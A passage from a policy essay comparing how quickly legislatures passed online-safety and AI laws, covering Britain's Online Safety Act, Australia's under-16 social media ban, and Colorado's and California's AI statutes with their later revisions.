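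Protection for children became stronger as the bill progressed. The draft did not cover fraudulent advertising or commercial pornography sites without user posts. Ministers added both before introducing the bill, after objections from the joint committee and others. During the pause in 2022, a coroner found that social media posts had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, aged 14, and her case featured heavily in later debates. The bill's slow passage left time for an outside event that happened to strengthen it, as the Snowden disclosures did for the GDPR.

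The Lords made some of the most practical improvements. Ministers had planned to list the kinds of content harmful to children in later regulations, but during the Lords stages they agreed to put the list in the bill itself. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill Debate* (2023) that companies and Ofcom would then know sooner what to prepare for. Mishcon de Reya's *The Online Safety Bill key amendments in the Lords* describes two more changes from the same months. Age checks for pornography would have to be "highly effective", which rules out asking visitors to tick a box, and the government accepted a timetable for bringing the main duties into force.

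Encrypted messages were the hardest technical problem. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. The bill let Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find images of child sexual abuse, even in private messages. WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather leave Britain than weaken their encryption, and many security researchers argued that no known method could scan encrypted messages without weakening the encryption.

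The government kept the clause, but on September 6, 2023, the last day of the Lords stages, a minister told peers that Ofcom could issue an order under it only where this was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. WhatsApp and Signal stayed in Britain. After four years of preparation, the government had a power that it said would not be used until suitable technology existed, which let child-safety campaigners and the companies each claim a partial victory. Ministers would probably have faced the same choice under a faster process, because the difficulty lies in the technology.

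By the time it passed, the Online Safety Bill had more than doubled in length, to around 300 pages. Privacy Laws & Business' *Online Safety Act passes into law but with phased entry into force* reports complaints that it was complex and incoherent, alongside praise from the NSPCC, a children's charity. The bill grew for political as well as technical reasons, since ministers could satisfy most critics by adding a clause and few critics asked for a shorter bill.

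Much of the harm from the delay fell on children. Parliament had already passed a law in 2017 requiring age checks on pornography sites, but the government repeatedly postponed the checks and abandoned them in October 2019, promising to reach the same goal through its wider online safety plans. The new age checks did not become compulsory until July 2025.

### Hurried laws from the same Parliament

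The government that took so long over online safety rushed other bills. In *Delivery vs deliberation*, a study for the British think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), Garner, Morris and colleagues (2024) examined lawmaking between 2019 and 2024. They argue that ministers sacrificed scrutiny for speed, and that the resulting laws often did not work. Neither of the two laws they examine closely is about technology.

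The Illegal Migration Act 2023 required the home secretary to arrange the removal of nearly everyone who arrived in Britain irregularly. The government introduced it without a public consultation or a published draft, and it included "placeholder" clauses that ministers meant to fill in later. MPs finished their work on it before they had an assessment of its economic effects. The government had still not brought the central duty to remove people into force when it lost office, mainly because it had nowhere to send them.

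The other case is the Retained EU Law Act 2023. It began as a bill that would have automatically cancelled, at the end of 2023, most of the EU rules Britain had kept after Brexit. It had a consultation and a normal timetable of nine months. As the deadline approached, ministers dropped the automatic cancellation and replaced it with a list of just under 600 laws to repeal. The time spent in Parliament helped to prevent a serious mistake, although the government had created the emergency by choosing the deadline.

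Garner and colleagues chose these laws to illustrate worrying trends, so their study can't be used to estimate how often hurried laws fail. Longer debate might not have saved the migration act either, because it failed for lack of a country willing to take people, a problem that was already well known. The study does show that ministers with a majority can choose how quickly to legislate. In the same Parliament, Conservative ministers published a draft bill on online safety and had a joint committee examine it, but did neither for irregular migration.

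### Australia's eight days

The Australian government introduced the *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* on November 21, 2024. The House of Representatives passed it on November 27 (Parliament of Australia, 2024) by 102 votes to 13 (Taipei Times, 2024). The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 19 (The Washington Times, 2024). The House accepted the Senate's amendments on November 29.

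A Senate committee had a few days to examine the bill. It gave the public 24 hours to comment and asked for submissions of one or two pages. It received 15,000 and reported on November 26, 2024, according to Cliffipedia's *Online Safety Amendment*. The government's formal response is dated June 18, 2026 (Australian Government, 2026), nearly 19 months after the report and six months after the ban took effect.

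The Greens and several independents opposed the bill, so Labor needed support from the opposition Liberal–National Coalition, which it got easily. The Coalition's leader, Peter Dutton, had promised a similar ban months earlier, and state governments were preparing their own. A federal election was due by May 2025, and neither main party wanted to enter it having blocked a popular measure. Competition for parents' votes got the bill passed quickly, whereas Britain's online safety law took years despite the government's large majority.

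Three days before the bill appeared, a parliamentary committee that had studied social media for six months published a report that did not recommend an age ban. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, called the law "rushed". An industry group objected that nobody could confidently explain how it would work, according to a news report republished by NewsLab.

The Coalition obtained one important change in exchange for its support. The government agreed to stronger privacy rules that bar platforms from making an official identity document the only way for users to prove their age. A veto player thus fixed a real weakness within a week, though the change also removed the most certain method of checking age.

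### What Parliament settled and what it left open

Australia's Parliament set the minimum age for social media accounts at 16, with no exception for children whose parents consent. It made platforms responsible for enforcing the limit, with fines of up to A$49.5 million, and set no penalties for children or parents. It gave platforms about a year to prepare and required an independent review within two years of the limit taking effect.

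Australia's law left two of the hardest questions to others. It does not specify which "reasonable steps" are enough, and it lets the communications minister exempt kinds of service by making rules. In 2024 the minister told Parliament that YouTube would be exempt. Her successor reversed that in July 2025 on eSafety's advice, which brought one of the services children used most under the ban without a vote on a new bill.

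In *Early days, early insights* (2026), eSafety's official evaluation of the ban's first months, the commissioner explains that the regulator has no formal power to declare which platforms the law covers. It published a list of ten that it believed were covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. If a company disagrees, a court must decide.

The government had also commissioned a trial of age-checking technology, but the law passed before the results came out. eSafety issued formal guidance on September 16, 2025, which left platforms 12 weeks of their one-year preparation period to apply it before the ban began on December 10.

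### What British age checks have achieved

The child protection duties in Britain's online safety law took effect on July 25, 2025. Ofcom reported that by that autumn the ten most popular pornography sites and most of the top 100 had introduced age checks. Sites with checks received more than three-quarters of the daily traffic to the top 100. The share of children who encountered age checks online rose from 30 to 47 percent, according to figures the government gave in January 2026, and 58 percent of parents thought the measures were already making children safer.

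Many people got around the checks, at least at first, by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a visitor appear to be in another country, where British rules don't apply. Ofcom found that daily use of VPN apps in Britain rose from about 650,000 people before the deadline to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Nobody knows how many of these users were children, and adults who don't want to give a pornography site a photograph of their face have just as much reason to use a VPN.

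Ofcom also found that British visits to pornography sites fell by nearly a third in the three months after the checks began. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because visits through a VPN count as foreign and some visitors will have moved to smaller sites without checks. These measures of compliance and traffic do not show that children see less harmful material, and Ofcom is assessing rules that it wrote itself.

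The fines have mostly gone to smaller companies. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. It fined another pornography company £1.35 million in February 2026. In March it fined 4chan, an American message board, a total of £520,000. 4chan had refused to pay an earlier fine of £20,000 and had sued Ofcom in a US court. Ofcom can ask British courts to block a site that ignores it, but collecting money from a company with no staff or property in Britain is much harder.

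Other parts of the act have been slow to take effect. The filtering tools that replaced the "legal but harmful" duties apply only to services on a register of the largest platforms. Ofcom had still not published that register at the end of 2025, more than two years after the act passed. One reason was a legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and feared it would have to verify the identities of its volunteer editors. The High Court rejected that challenge in August 2025.

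Some small forums run by volunteers closed or blocked British visitors because they could not manage the paperwork. More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the act, and Reform UK, a rising party on the right, has promised to repeal it. Labour, which came to power in July 2024, has kept the act and added to it. Since January 2026 platforms have had to treat sending unwanted sexual images as a priority offence, so they must act to prevent it as well as remove the images on request.

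The act's record with new technology is mixed. In November 2024, Ofcom announced that the act covered some chatbots, such as those that users build and share. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used Grok, the platform's chatbot, to make sexual images of real women and children. But a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time, and does not search the web or produce pornography, could fall outside the act. Britain has no general AI act that would cover such chatbots, and in February the government promised to extend the online safety rules to all chatbots.

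### Australia's first year

In June 2026 Australian authorities reported that platforms had restricted more than five million accounts, according to The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026). Meta had removed 1,536,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram by early December, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of the restricted accounts must have been duplicates or out of use. The total also doesn't show how many children left social media, because a child who loses one account may have others or open a new one.

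Surveys are more informative. eSafety questioned the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before the ban and again about three months after it started:

| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
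| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents at least somewhat in favor of the ban | 68.6% | 68.1% |

Accounts therefore fell by about a fifth, and use fell by much less. Use without an account does not break the law, and anyone can watch most YouTube videos without logging in. Most of the children reported little or no change in their well-being or in how they spent their time offline. The survey had no comparison group of children unaffected by the ban, so it cannot separate the ban's effects from ordinary changes over a few months, such as the children getting older.

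The more favorable figures in The Star come from other research by the regulator, which found that account ownership had dropped from 49.7 to 31.3 percent. The government released less favorable figures in March, which indicate that seven in ten children who had been on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still had accounts there, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). The surveys show falls of different sizes, but both indicate that most children who had accounts kept at least one.

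According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), an independent study in the *British Medical Journal* followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Between 15 and 19 percent of the adolescents reported using a fake account, and between 9 and 29 percent had used someone else's. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. This difference may mean that the law had a small effect, but the sample is too small to rely on.

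Children could keep their accounts easily. When eSafety asked why they still had one, 50.2 percent said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 percent said it had guessed their age wrongly. Claiming to be 16 or older was also common (37.1 percent), but few had used a VPN or asked a parent for help. eSafety concluded that the platforms had not yet created the conditions for the policy to work, and that it was too early to judge whether it would.

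Supporters of the ban have a reasonable answer to these numbers. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government compares the ban to the legal drinking age, which plenty of teenagers break but which still affects what parents allow and what children consider normal. A child loses little by staying off social media if friends stay off too, so a modest change in expectations could grow. The survey shows some sign of this, as the share of parents who felt pressure to follow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6 to 17.3 percent. The fall in parents' awareness counts against the ban, since a child who uses social media secretly may be less likely to ask for help.

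### Repairs, lawsuits and a constitutional challenge

The government responded to the poor early results by toughening the law. In June 2026 it announced that it would double the maximum fine, according to The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026). It introduced a bill on June 29, and the House of Representatives passed it on July 1 (Digital Policy Alert, *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*, 2026). A Senate committee spent longer on this bill than the earlier committee had spent on the original one, and backed it in late August, according to So's *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (2026).

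The bill also gave eSafety greater powers to obtain evidence from companies. The Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, objected in *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) that the government was following a bad law with permission for "regulatory fishing expeditions". By November the maximum fine had risen to A$99 million, according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026), although ABC News still gave the old figure on the same day.

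No court had yet imposed a fine of either size. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced plans to sue over Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, as The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026) reports.

The law's opponents were the first to go to court. Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney campaign group, asked the High Court to strike down the ban for violating the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. The seven judges heard the case on November 3 and 4. Reddit's lawyer called the law "ill thought out", according to AsiaOne, because it required no particular method of keeping children out and ignored gaming sites, where bullying also happens. He argued that the government should instead regulate any features of social media that worried it. The government replied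 that children are more vulnerable to addictive design because their brains are still developing, and that the ban is a modest and justified limit on political expression. The case was still pending in early December.

### Which faults came from haste

Some of the Australian law's problems seem to result from its passing through Parliament in only eight days. Parliament left the scope so uncertain that the minister could reverse her predecessor's position on YouTube, and Reddit could plausibly deny being covered. It also legislated before the technology trial had reported. Within seven months of the law taking effect, the government was seeking stronger investigative powers, which an ordinary committee inquiry might well have recommended at the outset. The late guidance gave platforms an excuse for weak age checks, though companies with the resources of Meta and Google could have checked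 more rigorously without it.

Australia's ban is easy to get around, but Britain also had a surge in VPN use as soon as its age checks began, despite spending years preparing them. Some people will get around any age limit on a service that can be reached from anywhere, and stricter checks require everyone, including adults, to hand over more information. More debate could have made that trade-off clearer to Australian legislators but could not have removed it. The same is true of the decision to restrict accounts but not viewing, which was part of the policy from the start.

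The British act's faults are harder to blame on either speed or delay. The act is long partly because many people had time to ask for additions, and it burdens small forums because its scope is very wide, as it already was in the white paper. Slow passage gave the Lords time to make the rules for children more precise. It also left children without effective age checks for years, and the long pause in 2022 added little scrutiny because hardly anyone in Parliament was working on the bill.

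Comparing 19 months in Parliament with eight days exaggerates the difference between the two legislatures, because the British act had to build a whole system of regulation, while Australia's added one duty to an existing system. A closer comparison is Australia's own Digital Duty of Care law, which also amended the Online Safety Act. *Australia to pass safety bill that could result in massive fines* (Campbell, 2026) described the law on the eve of its passage. It makes platforms responsible for preventing foreseeable harms, which is nearer to what Reddit's lawyer had recommended, and exposes them to multibillion-dollar fines, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Labor still had no Senate majority and this time relied on the Greens. Reaching a deal took months, as The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached*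 (2026) reports, and Parliament passed the law on November 25, 2026.

Britain is also moving toward an age limit. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted by 261 to 150 to ban under-16s from social media, defeating a Labour government with one of the largest Commons majorities in modern times. An act that became law on April 29 allows ministers to restrict children's access or particular features, and DLA Piper (2026) advised businesses to expect new rules soon after a public consultation. Ministers can study Australia's results before writing those rules, whereas Australian legislators had no earlier national ban to learn from, however long they debated.

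## AI laws in one-party American states: Colorado and California

Democrats have held both legislative chambers and the governorship in California since 2011 and in Colorado since 2019, so Republicans could not block an AI law in either state. In 2024 both legislatures passed ambitious AI bills that their Democratic governors disliked. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's bill and asked legislators to fix it, while Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's and asked a group of experts for advice. Each state has since replaced its first attempt with a milder law that relies mainly on disclosure.

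The two states focused on different risks. Colorado's law covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, so it applies to ordinary employers, banks and landlords. California's bills focused on the few companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models, and on the risk that one of those models could help cause a catastrophe.

### Colorado's 2024 act and its two years of revision

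Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced SB 24-205 on April 10, 2024, four weeks before the session had to end. The Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists nine successful amendments, eight of them in the last seven days of the session. The House received the bill on May 3 and passed it on May 8, the final day, by 41 votes to 22. The Senate accepted the House's changes a few hours later by 28 to 7. About six House Democrats and one Senate Democrat voted no, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

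Polis signed the bill on May 17 but told legislators in writing that he had reservations. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) quotes his call for industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect, more than 20 months later. In June Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, publicly promised to revise the law.

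Revising the act proved much harder than passing it. A bill by Rodriguez to narrow it died in May 2025. That August, Polis called legislators back for a special session, mainly to close a budget gap, and also put AI on the agenda. Technology companies and consumer groups could not agree on who should be liable when an AI system discriminates, so legislators only postponed the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. DU-CAID, which publishes reports on Colorado's AI bills, said the defining question of the 2026 session was what would happen to a replacement proposed by the governor.

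Rodriguez introduced that replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on May 14. The legislature passed the bill 11 days after its introduction, compared with 28 days for the earlier act, which critics had called rushed. But its drafters had been negotiating for two years, and legislators already knew the arguments.

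### What changed between the two acts

The 2024 act applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which made a consequential decision about someone or were a "substantial factor" in one. The 2026 act applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" such a decision. ZwillGen explains that the old test covered an output that assisted with a decision and could have altered it, while the new test requires the output to actually affect the result. Both acts cover decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

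| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty of care** | Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | None |
| **Impact assessments** | Every year and within 90 days of a major change, plus a risk management program | None, but companies must keep records for three years |
| **Notice before a decision** | Required, with a description of the system and its purpose | Required when a person encounters the system |
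| **Notice after a bad outcome** | The main reasons, how far the system contributed, and the type and source of the data | A plain description of the system's role, within 30 days |
| **Correcting data** | Available after a bad outcome | A right to request the data and correct factual errors |
| **Human review** | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | A right to request "meaningful" human review and reconsideration |
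| **Enforcement** | Attorney general only, with a defense for companies that found and fixed a violation and followed a recognized risk framework | Attorney general only, with 60 days' notice to fix a violation, where possible, until 2030 |

The largest change is that the new act removes the first two duties. The 2024 act required companies to look for "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact resulting from the use of an AI system, and to report it to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. The new act drops the term, according to the trade news site CFO Dive. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the act sets rules for how courts divide the blame between the developer of a system and the company that used it.

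Some other changes favor consumers. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the new act voids any contract clause that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology. Mondaq's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* says the act removes exemptions for some federally regulated companies, so it covers many that the old act left out. Holland & Knight, however, emphasize the act's new accommodations for insurers, lenders and health-care providers, so its reach in those industries will depend on how regulators and courts interpret them. Legislators also put a time limit on one concession to business. The final act ends the 60-day notice in 2030, while the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill as introduced gives no end date.

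### The xAI lawsuit and the new rules

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in April 2026 to stop him from enforcing the 2024 act, and argued among other things that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the old act while its replacement was pending, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI landscape* recounts. The replacement did not end the case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the lawsuit could still delay the new start date of January 1, 2027, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement remained suspended in early October.

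The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by the same date on what companies must tell people after a bad outcome. Weiser's office published a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) requested at least 12 months after the final rules appear. Weiser had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and Crenshaw objected that this does not bind future enforcement decisions. The objection matters in practice because Jena Griswold, who was elected in November to succeed Weiser, will take over within weeks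 of the start date.

Crenshaw also complained that the state had not published an estimate of the rules' cost. The second law shares this weakness with the first, even though legislators had two years to commission an estimate.

### Why Colorado rewrote its law

People disagree about whether the rewrite corrected a badly written act, rewarded lobbying, gave in to federal pressure or improved a sound idea.

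There is good evidence that the 2024 act was badly written. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto it because legislators had "rushed" it through without studying which harms existing laws already covered. The Chamber opposed the bill anyway, so its criticism is weak evidence, but the text contains an error that anyone can check. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) exempts calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and other everyday tools, unless they make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. But tools that do neither already fall outside the act's definition of high-risk, so the exemption has no effect. The 2026 text provides a usable test by excluding spreadsheets that need manual human analysis and do not use machine learning. A committee with more time might well have caught the error in the 2024 act.

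Mistakes like this do not explain why legislators removed the duty of care and the impact assessments. Those were clear enough to keep, but many companies did not want them. Technology companies opposed the bill from the start, obtained a delay and then a law without its most expensive duties. Lobbying is therefore a plausible explanation for the largest changes, although legislators could have concluded for themselves that the assessments would cost too much. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the 2024 act will never take effect. Legislators rewrote it in response to predictions and objections, with no record of what compliance cost or how much discrimination the act prevented.

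Federal pressure may have influenced the wording of Colorado's new act and made the deadline more urgent, but it did not start the revision. Colorado's leaders had promised in June 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, to revise the law. The timing of later events supports the idea of such pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state laws that the administration thought were holding back AI, and threatened to withhold some federal funds (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*). xAI sued four months later, and Rodriguez introduced the replacement four days after the court order. The new act also dropped the phrase that had attracted most of the criticism. The criticism continued even after the repeal, and *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026)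 reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out Colorado's repealed ban on algorithmic discrimination.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as an improvement because the new act focuses on the effects of AI systems rather than on the technology. Consumers still have the right to an explanation and to human review. These rights work well against individual errors, such as a credit file that belongs to someone else, but badly against discrimination, which usually becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. A woman who learns that software scored her job application cannot tell from her own case whether it scores women lower than equally qualified men. The 2026 act removed the 2024 act's requirement that employers check for this.

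The rewrite therefore made the law clearer and cheaper to follow but less suited to the harm that had prompted it. Polis's reservations when he signed the original law, and the error in its exemptions, support Madison's prediction that laws passed easily will soon need repair. Defenders of strong majorities can answer that the same party fixed the law before it harmed anyone. But the fix took two years and a postponement, which is slow for a party that could pass it without any other party's votes.

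### California's SB 1047 and the governor's veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and expensive modified versions of them. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. They would also have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly independent audit.

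The Senate approved an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The bill divided people who usually agree. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In August Wiener removed a proposed state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The legislature passed the bill at the end of that month.

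Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply the same strict standards to basic functions as to risky ones, regardless of where a company used a model. He still signed 18 narrower AI laws that year, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress*.

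Newsom asked several experts to advise the state, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and finished the report in June. The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents and protect whistleblowers, and that independent experts be able to assess models. It also advised combining any threshold based on computing power with other measures.

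### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, at first mainly to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July he added disclosure duties based on the working group's report. The legislature passed it in September, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
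|---|---|---|
| **Who it covers** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| **Harm it addresses** | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
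| **Main duty** | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models |
| **Shutdown** | Required | Not required |
| **Audits** | Independent audit every year | None, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| **Largest penalties** | 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first harmful violation, 30 percent for later ones | $1 million per violation |

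The main difference in liability between SB 1047 and SB 53 is what a developer has to do wrong. Under SB 1047, the state could have sued a developer for failing to use reasonable care, regardless of what was in its safety plan. Under SB 53, the state can penalize a large developer for failing to publish a framework, making false statements about risk or breaking its own published rules. A company that writes a weak framework and follows it has probably complied. SB 53's penalties are also much smaller. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $10 million for a first harmful violation. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

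SB 53 also does not address Newsom's main objection. He had criticized SB 1047 for relying on the size of a model, but the bill he signed uses the same computing threshold and adds one for the size of the company. If better training methods let a small company build a dangerous model with less computation, neither threshold would cover it. The two bills differ most in how much they require of the companies they cover. The working group gave good reasons for disclosure, but it also valued independent assessment, which the final law does not require.

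SB 53's reliance on disclosure is defensible, because nobody in 2024 knew how an auditor should test whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and the state can learn from published frameworks before it sets stricter standards. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, which suggests that at least one company it covers expected to be able to comply. But the law has been in effect for less than a year, which is too short to tell whether disclosure makes developers more careful.

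### How a governor can slow down his own party

Newsom belonged to the same party as the legislature's leaders but disagreed with them about this bill, so in Tsebelis's terms he was a separate veto player. California depends heavily on income taxes from people who work in technology or own shares in it, and a governor answers for the whole state's economy, while each legislator represents one district. Hamilton made a similar argument that people in different situations are less likely to make the same mistake. Governors and legislators can also face pressure from different lobbies, and a company that has lost in the legislature needs to persuade only the governor.

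Overriding the veto of SB 1047 required two-thirds of each chamber, and Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in both. But fewer than 50 of the 80 Assembly members had voted for the bill, short of the 54 needed. The legislature had also not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

In 2024, the Senate in Connecticut, also under full Democratic control, passed a bill much like Colorado's, but the House dropped it after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Veto counts therefore miss some bills that a governor's opposition stopped.

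Polis had the same power and chose not to use it, so Colorado and California make a useful comparison:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| First bill passes | May 2024 | August 2024 |
| Governor's decision | Signs with reservations | Vetoes |
| Replacement becomes law | May 2026 | September 2025 |
| Replacement takes effect | January 2027 | January 2026 |

California had a law in force a year before Colorado, and no company there spent money preparing for duties that later disappeared. Colorado's businesses prepared for two start dates under an act that never applied. The veto probably helped because it made California's legislators start over, with advice, while Colorado's negotiators had to edit a text that each side had spent months defending. California's task was also easier because SB 53 affects a handful of AI developers, whereas Colorado's act would have affected thousands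 of companies in many industries.

A veto also changes what happens if negotiations fail. In Colorado, a strict law would have taken effect, which gave consumer groups leverage. In California, there would have been no new law, which suited companies that opposed one. This may help explain why Colorado's replacement law still gives individuals rights they can use, although the 2025 postponement showed that legislators could weaken that leverage whenever the deadline approached.

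Neither state fits Stephenson's explanation of moderation very well. Democratic legislators in California had little reason to fear that Republicans would take over and repeal their laws. They made concessions because their own governor might refuse to sign their bills.

### What predicts whether a state AI bill passes

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), published by Brookings, examined 386 bills from all 50 states, using their status on October 20, 2025, and grouped them into three themes. Bills about how governments should manage AI passed most often (44 of 114, or 39 percent). Bills on transparency and trust passed 15.5 percent of the time, and bills to protect individuals, the group closest to Colorado's act, passed least often.

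The study then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions tend to go with a particular outcome. Each state was described by six conditions: income per person, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, the strength of the business environment, the governor's party and how the state's voters lean. The result is a set of separate paths to the same outcome, and a state can fit more than one.

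Four paths led to bills not passing. A weak business environment explained the most cases, followed by a less skilled workforce. The third path combined high income with Democratic-leaning voters, which Denford and colleagues attribute to strong technology lobbies in rich states. The fourth combined a Democratic governor with Republican-leaning voters. They suggest that Republican legislators in such states may hold up bills to deny the governor a victory. They describe this path, which resembles gridlock under divided government, as the weakest of the four.

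The evidence for gridlock is even weaker than that ranking implies, because the study recorded voters' leanings, not which party controlled each legislature. Kansas and Kentucky both had Democratic governors and Republican-leaning voters in 2025, but Republicans there had enough seats to override a veto. If they did not pass an AI bill, the most likely reason is that they did not want to. The study also counts bills still under consideration as not passed, and some of those may have become law in 2026.

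An earlier study by Parinandi and colleagues, which Grossmann discusses with Parinandi in *Making AI policy, are we falling behind or rushing in?*, measured party control more directly. It covered 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt an AI law, but the difference could be due to chance. The governor's party made no clear difference. High unemployment and inflation were more reliable predictors, and both made adoption less likely.

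Party mattered more in individual votes. On AI bills to protect consumers, the predicted chance that a legislator would vote yes was 99.8 percent for Democrats and 84 percent for Republicans. Both figures are high because legislative leaders rarely hold a final vote on a bill they expect to lose. The parties did not differ consistently on other AI bills, many of which promoted economic development. AI votes also became more partisan over the period, and by 2022 they divided the parties more than the average vote did.

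Colorado's 2024 vote fits this trend, but its 34–1 vote in 2026 does not. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) offer a likely explanation in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They surveyed 129 state legislators and studied four early AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Both parties could support mild rules such as notice and consent, Republicans because the burden was light and Democrats because they hoped to build on the rules later. Jacobson and colleagues call this "pseudo-consensus". If the 2026 vote was a pseudo-consensus, the agreement may end the first time legislators try to make the law stricter.

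All three studies examine whether bills pass or who supports them, so they cannot show which process produces better laws. If researchers count only passed bills as successes, they include Colorado's 2024 act, which never applied to anyone, and miss the work on SB 1047 that led to SB 53. They also give a bill that creates an advisory committee the same weight as one that regulates every employer in the state. To measure quality, researchers would have to follow each law after it passed, recording whether it took effect on time and what later amendments changed. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 new state AI laws by July 1, so researchers will soon have many laws to follow.

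## The European Union's AI Act and its early amendment

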